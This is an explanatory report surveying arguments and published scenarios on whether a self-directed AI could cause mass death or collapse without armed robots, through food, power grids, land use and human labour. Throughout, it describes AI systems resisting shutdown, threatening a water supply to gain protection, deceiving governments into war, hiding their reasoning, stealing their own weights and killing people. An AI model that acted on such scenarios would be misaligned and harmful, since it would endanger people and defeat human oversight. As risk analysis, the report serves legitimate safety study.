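# Could a self-directed AI harm humanity without robots? Food, atmosphere and infrastructure as routes to catastrophe

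## The question, its terms and the picture of armed machines

AI safety is the study of how artificial intelligence could cause serious harm and how people might prevent it. One of its oldest concerns is that people could lose control of a capable machine. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence, traces that concern to the computing pioneers Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener. A narrower question is whether an advanced AI system, acting on its own aims, could cause mass death or the collapse of societies without an army of machines, by disrupting food, power, water, climate or living systems.

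In films, a hostile AI usually attacks with an army of machines. In *The Terminator* (1984), a military computer starts a nuclear war and then sends armed machines after the survivors. In *I, Robot* (2004), household robots turn on the people of Chicago. The same image is common in the press. The Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI* describes the typical article as showing an evil-looking robot with a weapon under a headline about the rise of robots. The institute, a think tank that works on AI risk, says this picture wrongly implies that the danger depends on machines becoming conscious, turning evil and having bodies. It argues that a highly intelligent system whose goals conflict with ours "needs no robotic body, merely an internet connection".

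That may be right, but internet access alone would not starve anyone. The institute lists ways such a system could gain influence, such as outwitting financial markets and manipulating leaders, but does not explain how any of them would lead to deaths. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) found that arguments in the wider literature on sudden AI takeover also typically leave out the physical steps. Chin's own worked example, taken from a fictitious scenario, includes drones.

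### Self-directed AI, misuse and loss of control

A self-directed AI pursues an aim over many steps without a person directing each one. A chatbot that gives a farm manager an irrigation schedule is not self-directed, because the manager decides what to do with the schedule. The same model becomes part of a self-directed system if the manager connects it to the soil sensors and the valves, tells it to keep the crop healthy and goes home. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that autonomy belongs to the whole arrangement of model, tools, memory and permissions, so nobody can judge it from the model alone.

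The system need not be conscious or hostile. The Future of Life Institute compares it to a heat-seeking missile, whose behaviour is easiest to explain as the pursuit of a goal, whether or not it feels anything.

Misuse differs from self-directed harm in that a person supplies the harmful aim, and the AI may work exactly as its makers intended. Making AI more obedient would help against a self-directed system that departs from its instructions, but not against a user who gives it harmful instructions. Real cases could fall between the two. Suppose a fraudster tells an AI to make money on wheat, and the AI, unprompted, decides to disrupt the supply. A workable test is who chose the harmful step. The fraudster had a dishonest aim, but the AI chose to disrupt the supply, so the shortage counts as the work of a self-directed system.

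Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer reliably correct, restrain or stop an AI system. Experts have not agreed on a precise definition. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term only for cases in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has a broader definition, which covers people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" (quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI*, 2025). A system that ignored its operators for one afternoon could meet the European definition but not the Safety Report's.

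For *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), the AI safety organisation Apollo Research looked for a definition of loss of control that policymakers could use. It searched the AI literature, then aviation, defence and nuclear safety, and finally developed its own scale, which *Signals in the Noise* (2026) summarises. "Deviation" causes harm too small to have national consequences, "bounded" loss of control causes severe damage that people can still contain with difficulty, and "strict" loss of control is maximally severe and permanent.

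None of this requires an AI that seeks power. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) separates adversarial cases, in which a system seeks to undermine human control, from accidental ones. In one accidental case, many AI systems compete for resources so quickly that they drain energy supplies or financial liquidity before anyone can step in. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) also accepts that a system could escape control merely by being unpredictable, though it reviews evidence only on power-seeking systems.

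Losing control of a system is also different from being harmed by it. People might lose control of a system that then does very little, or they might switch a system off within the hour, but only after it has set off a failure that continues without it.

### Attack, side effect and threat

An indirect route is a way of harming people by damaging something they depend on, instead of attacking them with armed machines. An AI system could take such a route in three ways.

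A self-directed AI could attack deliberately. For example, a system that expects its operators to shut it down might disable a region's electricity supply to stop them. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, gives three main reasons why people might die when AI systems seize power. One is expediency, meaning that mass death could make the systems more likely to gain power or help them keep it. He also gives a reason against causing mass death: a system might need human allies for a while.

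Harm could also come as a side effect. An AI system that runs a fast-growing industry and is indifferent to farmers might take the river water that farms downstream need. The Future of Life Institute compares this kind of harm to people flooding an anthill when they build a hydroelectric dam, without hating ants. Redwood Research describes a more extreme case, in which AI systems expand industry until they boil the oceans or take the biosphere apart for energy and material. *But why would the AI kill us?* also defends the claim that an AI indifferent to people would destroy them. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, the researcher Andrew Critch tells several stories in which humanity dies out through AI, but no single person or machine is the cause.

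The ocean-boiling scenario takes place after AI systems have taken effectively all power and while they run an enormous industrial economy, so it assumes a world already full of machines under their direction. The harm is indirect, but the scenario hardly helps answer what an AI could do *without* those machines, and the diverted river is a much better test.

Finally, an AI system could threaten to cause such damage. A system with control over a city's water supply might demand more computing power, or legal protection from shutdown, in return for keeping the water running. If the city gives in, people keep their water but lose some of their power to decide. If it refuses, the system must either attack or back down. The threat's success therefore depends as much on whether the city believes it as on what the system can do, so a bluff could work.

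Only an attack or a threat requires the system to aim at harm, or at least be ready to cause it. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) sorts large-scale AI risks into six types by whose actions cause them, whether those actors are unified and whether they act deliberately. Similarly, only two of these types, weaponisation by criminals and by states, require someone to intend damage.

### What counts as a robot

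In this report, "armed machines" means mobile robots, drones or vehicles that injure people directly. Three cases show how much the question still covers when these machines are excluded.

Few people would call a water pump bolted to the floor a robot, yet it can move thousands of tonnes of water on instructions from a computer. Industrial control systems are the computers that operate equipment such as pumps, valves and circuit breakers. An AI system with access to one can change the physical world without anything resembling a body.

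An automated factory is harder to classify. It may contain hundreds of robot arms, which are robots in the everyday sense, but they are fixed in place and do not pursue people. The factory matters because of what it makes, such as fertiliser for the food supply, or drones that could serve as the army the AI lacks.

A delivery drone is a mobile robot by any definition. While it carries groceries, it is unarmed and part of the food system, like lorries and warehouses. If a person or an AI flies it into a crowd, it becomes an armed machine with no change to its hardware.

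"Without robots" can only mean without armed machines, not without any machines, because an indirect route runs largely through equipment that people have already installed and still maintain. It may also run through people who carry out physical tasks for an AI because it pays, deceives, threatens or persuades them. Sienicki and Sienicki treat a robotic body as one channel of influence alongside software interfaces, communication networks, organisations and human operators. They caution that experiments in which language models use software tools do not establish that such models could reliably operate critical infrastructure. Whether an AI would need robots to survive once the people who maintain it had gone is a separate question.

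### Extinction, collapse and disempowerment

Writers on AI risk often conflate three outcomes. Extinction is the death of every human. Civilisational collapse is the loss of the institutions and industry that support most people now alive, though some people survive. Disempowerment is a lasting loss of human influence over the future, with or without mass death.

A disaster that killed seven billion people would not be extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people live in scattered places and that some depend far less than others on infrastructure, so a process that destroyed every global institution would still need some further mechanism to reach the last survivors. Disempowerment could happen while electricity and food supplies continued as normal.

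Their paper sets this out as simple probability. Let C be a civilisation-scale catastrophe that involves AI, and let E be any permanent endpoint: extinction, irreversible collapse or permanent disempowerment. Let Q be the chance of avoiding all of these if C happens. Then

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C)

The last term covers permanent losses that can happen without a disaster, such as a slow handover of decisions to machines. Sienicki and Sienicki give no numbers, so the ones here are invented for illustration. If the chance of catastrophe were 10%, catastrophes would add one percentage point to the total with Q at 90%, and five with Q at 50%. Evidence that AI could black out a continent is relevant to P(C) but has almost no bearing on Q.

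Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, assumes a complete takeover by AI systems, which by definition disempowers humanity. He estimates an expected death toll of about half of all living people, and about a 25% chance of literal extinction. So although he takes AI takeover very seriously, he thinks some people would probably survive it. He calls these low-effort notes on a very speculative topic, and the figures deserve no more weight than that.

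The same care applies to time. A society that has not recovered after twenty years has not thereby shown that it never will.

### The chain from cause to catastrophe

Sienicki and Sienicki separate pathways (how harm starts and travels), barriers (what could stop it) and endpoints (where it finishes), and hold that each step from one stage to the next needs its own evidence. Applied to indirect routes, their approach gives a chain of six links:

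1. An aim or an error: the AI system pursues something harmful or makes a harmful mistake.
2. Access: it can reach equipment, accounts or people through which to act.
3. A physical effect: something people depend on stops working or becomes unsafe.
4. Spread: the damage passes to other places or other systems.
5. Failed response: people do not contain it in time.
6. Failed recovery: people cannot restore what they lost before the losses become catastrophic or permanent.

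The first two links draw on the three conditions for loss of control in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*: capability (what a system can do), propensity (what it tends to do given the chance), and a setting that gives it the opportunity. The last two depend on what the report calls resilience, a society's ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks.

The later links in the chain can share causes with the earlier ones, which can make the whole chain more likely than its six links might suggest. If each link had an even chance of holding, given the ones before it, the chain would complete once in 64 times. But a power failure that stops food deliveries may also cut off the telephones that officials need to organise relief, making a failed response more likely. Recovery in one system can also depend on others. After Hurricane Sandy struck New York in 2012, the airports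 reopened fairly quickly, but flights stayed late because road and rail delays kept airline staff from getting to work.

Each later section examines some of these links. Food models, for instance, cover spread and recovery but not access, while laboratory tests of AI systems mostly cover the first two links.

In a hypothetical food crisis, several large grain traders let an AI system decide what to buy, store and ship, with profit as its target. In a year of poor harvests, the system holds grain back to raise profits, which it can do because the traders stopped approving each order long ago. Ships sail late or half empty, and countries that import most of their food run short. As prices climb, other governments ban exports, which spreads the shortage to places the system never dealt with. Officials take weeks to find the cause, and the traders hesitate to switch the system off because their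 staff can no longer do the work by hand. Hungry farmers eat their seed grain, so the next harvest fails as well.

Any step in that story could fail. A trader might notice the full silos, a government might open its reserves, or the next season's rain might be good. If every step succeeded, the result would be a famine, perhaps a terrible one, that most of humanity would survive.

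## Arguments over whether an AI would need robots

The grain-trading system in that example owned no machines. It placed orders that dockers, ships' crews and silo managers carried out. People who argue that an AI could do great harm without a body start from the fact that much physical work begins with a message, a payment or a command from a computer.

Holden Karnofsky, a grant-maker who writes about AI risk, made the argument at length in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), on his blog Cold Takes. He sets aside why AI systems might turn on people and asks only whether they would win if they did. His case has four premises:

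1. An AI system can do any job that a person could do remotely from a computer.
2. Remote work is enough to produce physical effects, because the system can pay, persuade or threaten people and can operate equipment that runs on software.
3. So many copies of the system can run at once that they rival humanity in numbers and skill.
4. The copies can find somewhere to run where people cannot switch them off.

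Karnofsky concludes that if such copies worked together against humanity, they could kill, enslave or confine everyone. He asks readers to imagine a huge, fast-growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. Most people would find that alarming, even though nobody on that planet could physically touch anyone on Earth.

### Hiring, asking and persuading

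The second premise matters most for indirect routes, and some evidence supports it. *How will AIs be able to affect us if they’re digital?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares an AI without a body to crime bosses who ran their empires from prison. It cites language models that planned a storytelling event and invited people to it, and another that accidentally drew hundreds of people to a Halloween parade that did not exist. It also notes that when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, a chatbot model that tended to flatter its users, so many of them demanded it back that some OpenAI researchers were surprised.

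By 2026 AI agents could hire people openly. RentAHuman, a website that opened that February, carries their advertisements for physical jobs. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* reported more than 11,000 advertisements, including one for counting pigeons in Washington at $30 an hour. One agent helping to run a convention noticed that the beer was running low and paid someone to deliver more. But advertisements do not always lead to completed jobs. Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) describes how its reporter earned nothing.

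Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI, doubts that such help would get an AI very far. In *The AI safety debate is focusing on the wrong threats* (2023), published in his newsletter Understanding AI, he recalls that the physicist Leo Szilard realised in 1939 that nuclear fission could make a new kind of bomb. Building it took tens of thousands of people and billions of dollars, and President Truman, not the physicists, decided how to use it. Lee argues that an AI with an idea for a superweapon would also depend on other people. It would need co-conspirators who could keep a secret from friends and family for months or years, and he finds it hard to imagine how a system that can never meet anyone in person would inspire such loyalty.

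The fondness for GPT-4o suggests that Lee underestimated how attached people can become to a machine, though asking a company to restore a product is far less extreme than joining a conspiracy. An indirect route might not need conspirators. A crew could sail a grain ship half empty without being loyal to the AI or even knowing it exists, as long as their instructions looked normal. Lee's objection is stronger against an AI trying to build something new in secret than against one that misdirects work people already do.

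### Counting the copies

For the third premise, Karnofsky uses a report by the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra on the computing power that a human-level system might need. He assumes that training the system takes 10^30 calculations and that running one copy takes 10^14 calculations a second. A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds. The computing power that trained the system could therefore run

10^30 ÷ (10^14 × 3.15 × 10^7) ≈ 320 million

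copies for a year. Karnofsky calls this several hundred million, and compares it with the world's working-age population, of which it is between 5 and 10%. The copies could then earn money and rent more hardware, which might bring their number into the billions.

Because the result is a ratio, an error in either input changes it by the same factor. Karnofsky's figure for the computing power needed to run each copy is a tenth of the report's central estimate. If he had used the central estimate and changed nothing else, he would have got 32 million copies, although he notes that using the central estimates for both inputs would give more copies than his own figure. Even 32 million copies would be an enormous workforce, able to write software, trade shares and talk to people all day, but unable to do physical work such as climbing a pylon.

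Robots reappear in the fourth premise. Karnofsky suggests that AI systems could get human allies to rent property and servers for them, or could use a company's servers for their own plans while making them appear busy with ordinary work. From such a "headquarters" they might build factories, robots and military equipment. He also thinks that people will probably have put AI in charge of many robots by then, because doing so is profitable. In one of his endings, the AI systems need no new hardware because they get so deep into the world's computers that they can disable most other people's equipment. For the most part, though, he shows how an AI could begin without robots, and his account of how it would win is closer to the films than his comparison with another planet suggests.

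### If everyone died, the AI might too

Yudkowsky wrote that losing a conflict with a powerful AI would be at least as deadly as everybody on Earth falling over dead within the same second. Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, replies that in that case the AI would probably lose too, because people run the power stations and replace the many parts of the grid that break. The graphics processors that AI runs on last about five to seven years, and making new ones takes one of the most complicated supply chains in the world. Each step depends on only a few key firms, and much of the know-how is in the heads of engineers who learned it as apprentices.

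Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues go further in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*. They expect that a superintelligent AI, one better than people at almost any mental task, would try to preserve humanity, because people are as fundamental to its existence as oxygen-producing plants are to ours. That comparison is less reassuring than it sounds, because people have long known that they depend on plants for oxygen and still clear forests.

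Heninger considers four objections to his argument. One is that the AI might work out for itself how to run power stations and chip factories. He accepts that it might, but without practice it could not be confident, so it would be risking its future on untested skills. Robots with excellent hands would reduce the risk but not remove it, since most people have excellent hands and still find it hard to learn a trade.

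Heninger argues that people would notice if an AI practised first. They may struggle to tell whether a clever system is lying about its aims, but they could see it making semiconductors. He also doesn't think the AI could easily force or persuade skilled workers to keep everything going while it learned from them. It would need all the relevant people, in many countries and with many different beliefs, which is much harder than winning over a small group of its own choosing.

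The last objection is that the AI might not care whether it survived. Heninger replies that an AI with long-term goals has a reason to survive so that it can pursue them. An AI without such goals might not mind dying, but it would also have less reason to seize control of the world's resources. He admits that murder-suicide happens among humans and that the possibility of an AI doing the same still deserves thought.

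### Living on salvage

A commenter on the AI Impacts post complained that Heninger had never tried to solve the problem from the AI's side, and so had missed some obvious partial solutions, such as salvage.

Suppose everyone dies at once and leaves behind a single AI of human ability, running on a solar-powered chip, with two remote-controlled robots. The electricity grid fails within days, but this system does not use it. The robots collect chips and solar panels from empty houses, and each set runs another copy of the AI. They build crude new robots out of car parts, so two become four and four become eight. The abandoned data centres hold a vast stock of processors, which might work for decades if the copies kept them cool and free of dust, far longer than Heninger's five to seven years. Solar panels last 25 to 30 years. Eventually the copies might make new chips by slow, simple methods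 that produce too little for any company to use today.

The reply is ingenious, but the plan could fail in several ways. If makeshift robots build more robots from scrap, each generation may be less reliable than the last, while the original pair wears out. An accident in the first weeks could end the project.

Much also depends on how much hardware the AI needs. If a computer like the one in a self-driving car can run a robot, salvaged chips could support a growing number of robots. If each robot needs thousands of top-end processors, working chips might run out before the robots learned to make more. If a copy of the AI needs 10^14 calculations a second, as Karnofsky assumes, one data-centre processor could in theory run it.

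Even if salvage could work, an AI that could wait would do better to become independent first. The reply does show that the AI would be gambling, rather than almost certainly committing suicide as Heninger argued. It also still includes robots, though only two clumsy ones.

Alexey Turchin, who studies extinction risks, argues in *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* that an AI which wants to kill everyone and rule afterwards must first build machines that can run without people. RAND, an American research institute, likewise found that an AI trying to cause human extinction would have to keep operating without humans. Turchin expects some of the machines to be humanoid robots, used to operate equipment designed for human hands rather than as soldiers. Chip factories would be the hardest part, and the whole system would have to grow to about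 the size of the world economy.

He guesses, without giving a calculation, that construction might take about a year. The AI would be most vulnerable during that time, because other countries might notice and attack. Microscopic machines that copy themselves, often called nanotechnology, could in theory avoid the problem by growing fast and out of sight. Turchin leaves them out of his main scenario because many people think they are unlikely. Lee points to a major scientific review in 2006, which found that nobody could reliably predict whether such machines were feasible, and he knows of no meaningful progress since.

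### When could AI do without people?

In January 2026 Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, proposed "self-sufficient AI" as a milestone for this kind of independence in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. The term means AI systems, together with their chips, power supply and machines, that could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. Just to keep running, they would have to maintain power lines and buildings. To grow, they would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build more data centres and power stations. In the long run they would also need new inventions, as old sources of energy and materials ran out.

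Cotra thought such a population of AI systems might exist within five years and more likely than not would exist within ten. Two months later, some of her other January predictions were already starting to come true, which led her to write that she had underestimated AI capabilities again (The Cognitive Revolution, *It's Crunch Time*, 2026).

Cotra's milestone depends on what people choose to build as well as on how clever the AI is. If people still maintained the power stations, even a brilliant system might be unable to keep running without human help. But Cotra expects AI companies and chip makers to automate their own work as soon as they can, since that would be faster and cheaper. This weakens Heninger's point that people would notice an AI practising these skills, because the people who noticed might be paying for it to practise.

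Cotra and Lee debated the question in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026), for the magazine *Asterisk*. Lee put the chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years at less than 10%. His median guess was 50 years, and he gave a 10 or 20% chance that it would never happen.

Cotra and Lee first disagree about why humanoid robots are not yet very useful. Cotra suspects that the main problem is their software, in which case better AI could quickly make existing bodies useful. Lee thinks the bodies are a long way behind too. A human hand is full of touch sensors, and a human body can work for decades, whereas a robot that needed a new elbow motor every week would not be worth having. He gives the example of Starship, whose small delivery robots already worked well when he visited the company six years earlier. He wrote then that the robots seemed about to be everywhere, but they still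 are not, although the company has grown a lot.

The number of robots matters as well. Lee estimates that it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a good prototype to 100 million or a billion affordable robots. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, studied factory building, supplies of parts and past surges such as wartime tank production. Assuming that demand for robots leaps at the end of 2027, they estimate that by the end of 2030 factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year, and plausibly 5 to 10 million, up from about 16,000 in 2025. The tightest limit is the supply of precision gears for the joints. The world makes enough of these for roughly 500,000 humanoids a year.

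At 10 million a year, it would take ten years to make 100 million robots. If output doubled every year from that level, it would take between three and four years. So Lee's lower figure is reasonable if output grows slowly but too long if it grows fast. Denain and Rivière assume that people run the factories, and they leave out robots building robots, which could speed up production later.

Lee's other worry is tacit knowledge, which workers have but never write down. He imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears while the machines and textbooks remain. The rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan each know some small thing, such as the setting that stops a particular machine from failing. Cotra replies that companies will already have trained AI on many of these tasks because it is profitable, and that a sufficiently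 capable system could learn the rest from textbooks and trial and error. Her second answer is weaker if nobody is left to keep the power on during the trials.

The chip factory also depends on a long supply chain. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, asked about the thousands of parts and materials involved, whose production nobody has much incentive to automate. Cotra thinks general-purpose robots would do this work. Lee expects companies to automate 95 to 99% of a job with specialised machines and hire a person for the rest. That person would have to be on site, for example at a mine in Chile if the AI needs something from it.

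Although their dates differ, both can imagine an earlier stage at which people wearing cameras and earpieces do physical work while an AI tells them exactly what to do. Lee thinks this could be possible a decade or more before robots can replace everyone, if people were willing. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* also puts AI-directed human labour before autonomous robot factories, because directing people requires advances in thinking but not in hardware.

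Cotra asks whether a thousand unskilled workers might be enough for such an AI, with millions of robots doing the rest. Lee thinks tens of millions of people is more realistic. Cotra also guesses tens of millions for today's AI systems, and she would like someone to map the whole chain and track how the number falls.

### Harming people and outliving them

Turchin writes that an AI could kill everybody and itself without robots, and that it could also rule without them by enslaving people. In his view, it would need an independent robotic infrastructure only if it wanted to go on ruling in a world without humans. This distinction clears up much of the dispute. Karnofsky mostly asks whether AI systems could defeat people, while Heninger asks whether they could live without them, so both could be right.

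Heninger's objection is therefore an argument against extinction caused by a careful AI with long-term plans, but a much weaker one against famine. The tens of millions of workers such an AI would need are about 1% of humanity or less, so in principle it could lose most of the world's population and keep them. In practice those workers need food, fuel, spare parts and functioning states, and nobody knows how far society could shrink before chip production stopped. In a later Planned Obsolescence post, Cotra says that in every major sector, taking away all the humans still cuts output by 100%. Combine harvesters, for example, would sit idle without farm workers.

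The restraint is also stronger for some routes than for others. A long power failure would hurt the AI at least as quickly as it hurt people, because processors stop immediately without electricity. A food shortage would affect the AI only through the workers who went hungry. An AI that understood its position would therefore have a stronger reason to keep the power on than to keep everyone fed.

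That assumes an AI that plans ahead. If a trading system's target is this year's profit, a collapse in chip production six years from now doesn't affect that target. Heninger is probably right that such a system would have little reason to take over the world, but it could still cause a shortage.

An AI might also value its survival but misjudge the danger, either by expecting the damage to stay in one country or by overrating its ability to manage without people. Cotra expects a period when nobody can be sure how replaceable the last few human workers are, and an AI could get this wrong as easily as a person could. Richards and colleagues think extinction by a rogue superintelligence is extremely unlikely, but they accept that AI could accidentally help to kill millions, and say that flawed, less intelligent systems are more likely to do it. They also mention the Late Devonian period, when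 the spread of plants, which had no aims, changed the atmosphere and probably helped to wipe out three-quarters of all species.

Dependence would not restrain an AI that was indifferent to its own survival, either. Heninger's reply works for goals that need constant attention, but a system might want a single result that needs no upkeep, and it would have no reason to survive after achieving it.

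Threats are different because they work only if people are alive to obey them. Cotra thinks it plausible that AI systems could take over the world and keep control of it while still relying on humans for important physical work. That dependence would make some threats hard to believe. If an AI threatened to shut down the grid that powers its own data centres, officials might reasonably assume it was bluffing and refuse to comply. It could carry out a threat to a distant city's water supply with far less harm to itself. As automation advances, an AI would also need the cooperation of fewer people. Cotra warns that once that number is in the thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced workers or willing defectors could be enough.

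## What the AI does in published takeover and extinction scenarios

An AI that still needs human workers can't kill everyone without endangering itself, so a takeover scenario has to explain who or what runs the power stations afterwards. Three scenarios from 2025 differ on this. The middle chapters of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, tell the story of an AI called Sable. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, is a detailed forecast with two endings. In the "race" ending, the United States and China compete to build superintelligence and humanity dies. Joshua Clymer's *How AI Takeover Might Happen in Two Years* describes what he calls his worst nightmare as an AI safety researcher.

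In two further scenarios, no AI seizes power. In one story from *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025), people starve because machines have taken over the farmland. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) describes an attack on power grids that pushes an already weakened world into collapse.

Disease causes most of the deaths in the three takeover stories. Hunger is the main cause of death in only one of the five scenarios, and that scenario includes many robots.

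| Scenario | What starts the harm | What kills people | Food or air | When robots appear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sable | An AI escapes from its company and engineers a plague | Disease, then probably deliberate killing | Only at the end, when crops fail and the planet overheats | As the plague kills workers, androids replace them |
| *AI 2027*, race ending | AI systems deceive both governments in an arms race | Biological weapons, then drones | Factories and solar panels take land and pollution grows, but neither is the main killer | Before the killing, in the millions |
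| Clymer | An AI tricks two great powers into a war | War, engineered disease and hunger | Both: the disease spreads through the air and ruins crops | Armed robots fight during the collapse, but robots outnumber human workers only in 2031 |
| Critch and Tsimerman, unintentional | People hand work and politics to machines | Mostly starvation | Both: farmland disappears and pollution rises | Years before the deaths |
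| Kasirzadeh | Years of smaller harms, then an attack on power grids | Unrest and war, with no death toll given | Neither | Never |

### Disease first, hunger later

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a company called Galvanic tests its AI, Sable, by running it on 200,000 processors for 16 hours to solve hard mathematical problems. Sable learns to hide its reasoning, influences the version that Galvanic later sells, and steals a copy of itself. According to SuperSummary's guide to the book, Sable wants a disease that will let it choose whom to save. The blogger Scott Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* that Sable doesn't kill everyone at once because nobody would be left to maintain the data centres. Heninger raised the same problem as an objection to sudden extinction.

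The plague makes Sable indispensable. People give it the world's processors so that it can design a cure for each patient. Six months after the outbreak, a tenth of humanity is dead, and the survivors stop resisting automation because there are too few workers. Factories later begin making androids to replace the dead.

Food and climate matter only after Sable has made itself superintelligent, three years after it left the laboratory. It then builds so many fusion reactors that their heat boils the oceans. Anyone who survived that would starve, because solar collectors had destroyed the crops or a swarm of panels around the sun had blocked the light. In *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares trace the boiling oceans to a paper that Robert Freitas published in 2000, whose physics this section does not assess. They think the AI would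 probably kill people deliberately before any of this happened. Sable already runs the world's industry by that stage, so ruining harvests does not help it win.

In *AI 2027*, governments build the robots themselves. The American AI tells the US military that China is developing terrifying weapons, and the Chinese AI tells its own military the same about America. Both countries set up special industrial zones, where the AI instructs human builders through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of 2028, the zones are making a million robots a month, or 12 million a year. That is more than Denain and Rivière thought plausible even for the end of 2030, although the scenario's figure includes robots of every kind and a superintelligence manages the factories. The scenario's authors have since revised their forecasts.

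By early 2030 the robot economy has filled its zones and much of the ocean. For about three months it spreads around human settlements, covering prairies and ice caps with factories and solar panels. Then the AI decides that people are in the way and kills most of them with biological weapons, and drones kill the survivors. Until then nobody is hungry, and most people live on a luxurious state income. The AI kills people because land is short, long before the shortage could starve them.

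Clymer's AI, U3, has far fewer machines to work with. In his story, people still outnumber robots by a million to one in August 2026, so U3 relies on human workers, many of whom don't know what they are helping to make. It uses fake intelligence reports to lead the United States and China into war, hoping they will use nuclear weapons, but they don't. It then releases diseases that infect both people and crops. U3 has protected some criminal groups and cult leaders in advance, and they and their followers staff its hidden factories while governments collapse. By January 2027 only 3% of humanity is alive. Many survivors can filter their air but have no safe food. U3 eventually houses them in glass domes, because it has kept a trace of morality and looking after them takes few of its resources.

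A reader commented that 3% of humanity could not keep the necessary industry running. Three percent is about 250 million people, more than the tens of millions that Cotra and Lee guessed an AI would need. But the workers would have to be well fed, skilled and in the right places, and Clymer's survivors are starving and scattered. Clymer covers the recovery of industry in a few sentences, although it may be the hardest thing U3 does.

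### Farmland for machines

Andrew Critch and the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman wrote their taxonomy for people who hear that AI might cause extinction and ask "But how?". They define omnicide as the killing of all or almost all humans, and they sort it by whether anyone meant to kill and, if so, who. Each of the five categories has its own story:

1. Unintentional: machines displace people, who mostly starve.
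2. Intentional, by states: automated drone forces turn border incidents into a world war.
3. Intentional, by institutions: a robotics company at war with governments releases a biological weapon.
4. Intentional, by individuals: small groups who want humanity dead use AI to plan an attack.
5. Intentional, by AI: two AI systems seize power with the help of human supporters and later exterminate everyone.

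An event that fits several categories goes into the first of them. In the fifth story, the AI systems keep the surviving humans comfortable until the systems have secretly built enough robots to run an economy without humans. Turchin argued that an AI would have to act in that order.

The unintentional story begins in 2026, when companies start to leave their business correspondence to language models and customers come to prefer the models to human staff. From 2027 humanoid robots do laundry, accounts and deliveries, and they soon make up about 2% of the human-shaped figures in big cities. People befriend the robots because they listen patiently and keep secrets. By 2029 people are publicly debating whether robots deserve rights, and more and more places grant them. Politicians who do whatever their AI advisers recommend get good results, so some countries eventually let AI systems stand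 for office.

In one scenario, robots join the workforce in 2030 as legal persons. They are organised in unions and promise to give their earnings to charity. They soon make and buy most of the world's goods. Humans become a minority of customers and then a minority of voters.

After that, in one region after another, it becomes more profitable to cover fields with solar panels and other equipment for machines than to farm them. Food runs short, and fewer people can compete for it. Some regions also fill with pollution that poisons people but doesn't damage machines. People protest, with little effect. A few turn to violence, and the machines quickly kill them as pests. Within a few years of the world giving up agriculture, most of the remaining people have died of hunger or other side effects of the machine economy.

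Robots kill few people directly in this scenario. Most of the deaths happen because machines can pay more than people for land. Nobody needs to hack anything or keep a secret, and each sale of a field may be legal. But this is hardly a scenario about AI without robots, because robots have taken nearly every job, do most of the spending and hold much of the vote.

Critch and Tsimerman don't estimate how much land the machines would need. Their ending also depends on almost every country giving up its farms, but a single populous state that protected its fields could keep hundreds of millions of people alive. Families who grow their own food don't need wages to eat, so they would starve only if someone took or poisoned their land. The dates are also too early. If the 2% figure applied to a whole city of ten million, the city would have about 200,000 humanoid robots, and the world made about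 16,000 in 2025. A later date would not change how the famine happens, but it would give people more time to pass laws against it.

### Sudden and slow catastrophe

In the usual AI catastrophe scenario, which Kasirzadeh calls "decisive", an abrupt, large-scale event causes human extinction or irreversible decline. In her "accumulative" alternative, many smaller disruptions weaken society over the years until an event it might once have survived causes it to collapse. Chin similarly treats sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks.

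Her example, "the perfect storm MISTER", is set in 2040. The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, and faked images and recordings have made it hard to believe anything. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents, and billions of people lose electricity. Markets crash, and years of disinformation make it harder to restore order. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

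Kasirzadeh's scenario is the clearest published case of an indirect route that involves no robots, but she doesn't say who launched the attack. If criminals or a state used AI as a tool, the scenario belongs under misuse. She also doesn't describe how people die. A long blackout would presumably threaten food and water, but she mentions neither.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, as COVID-19 showed when an outbreak in one region disrupted economies everywhere. That is a good reason to expect damage to spread, but much weaker evidence that the world would fail to recover, because countries also shared vaccines and resumed trade. She calls for computer simulations to test her hypothesis.

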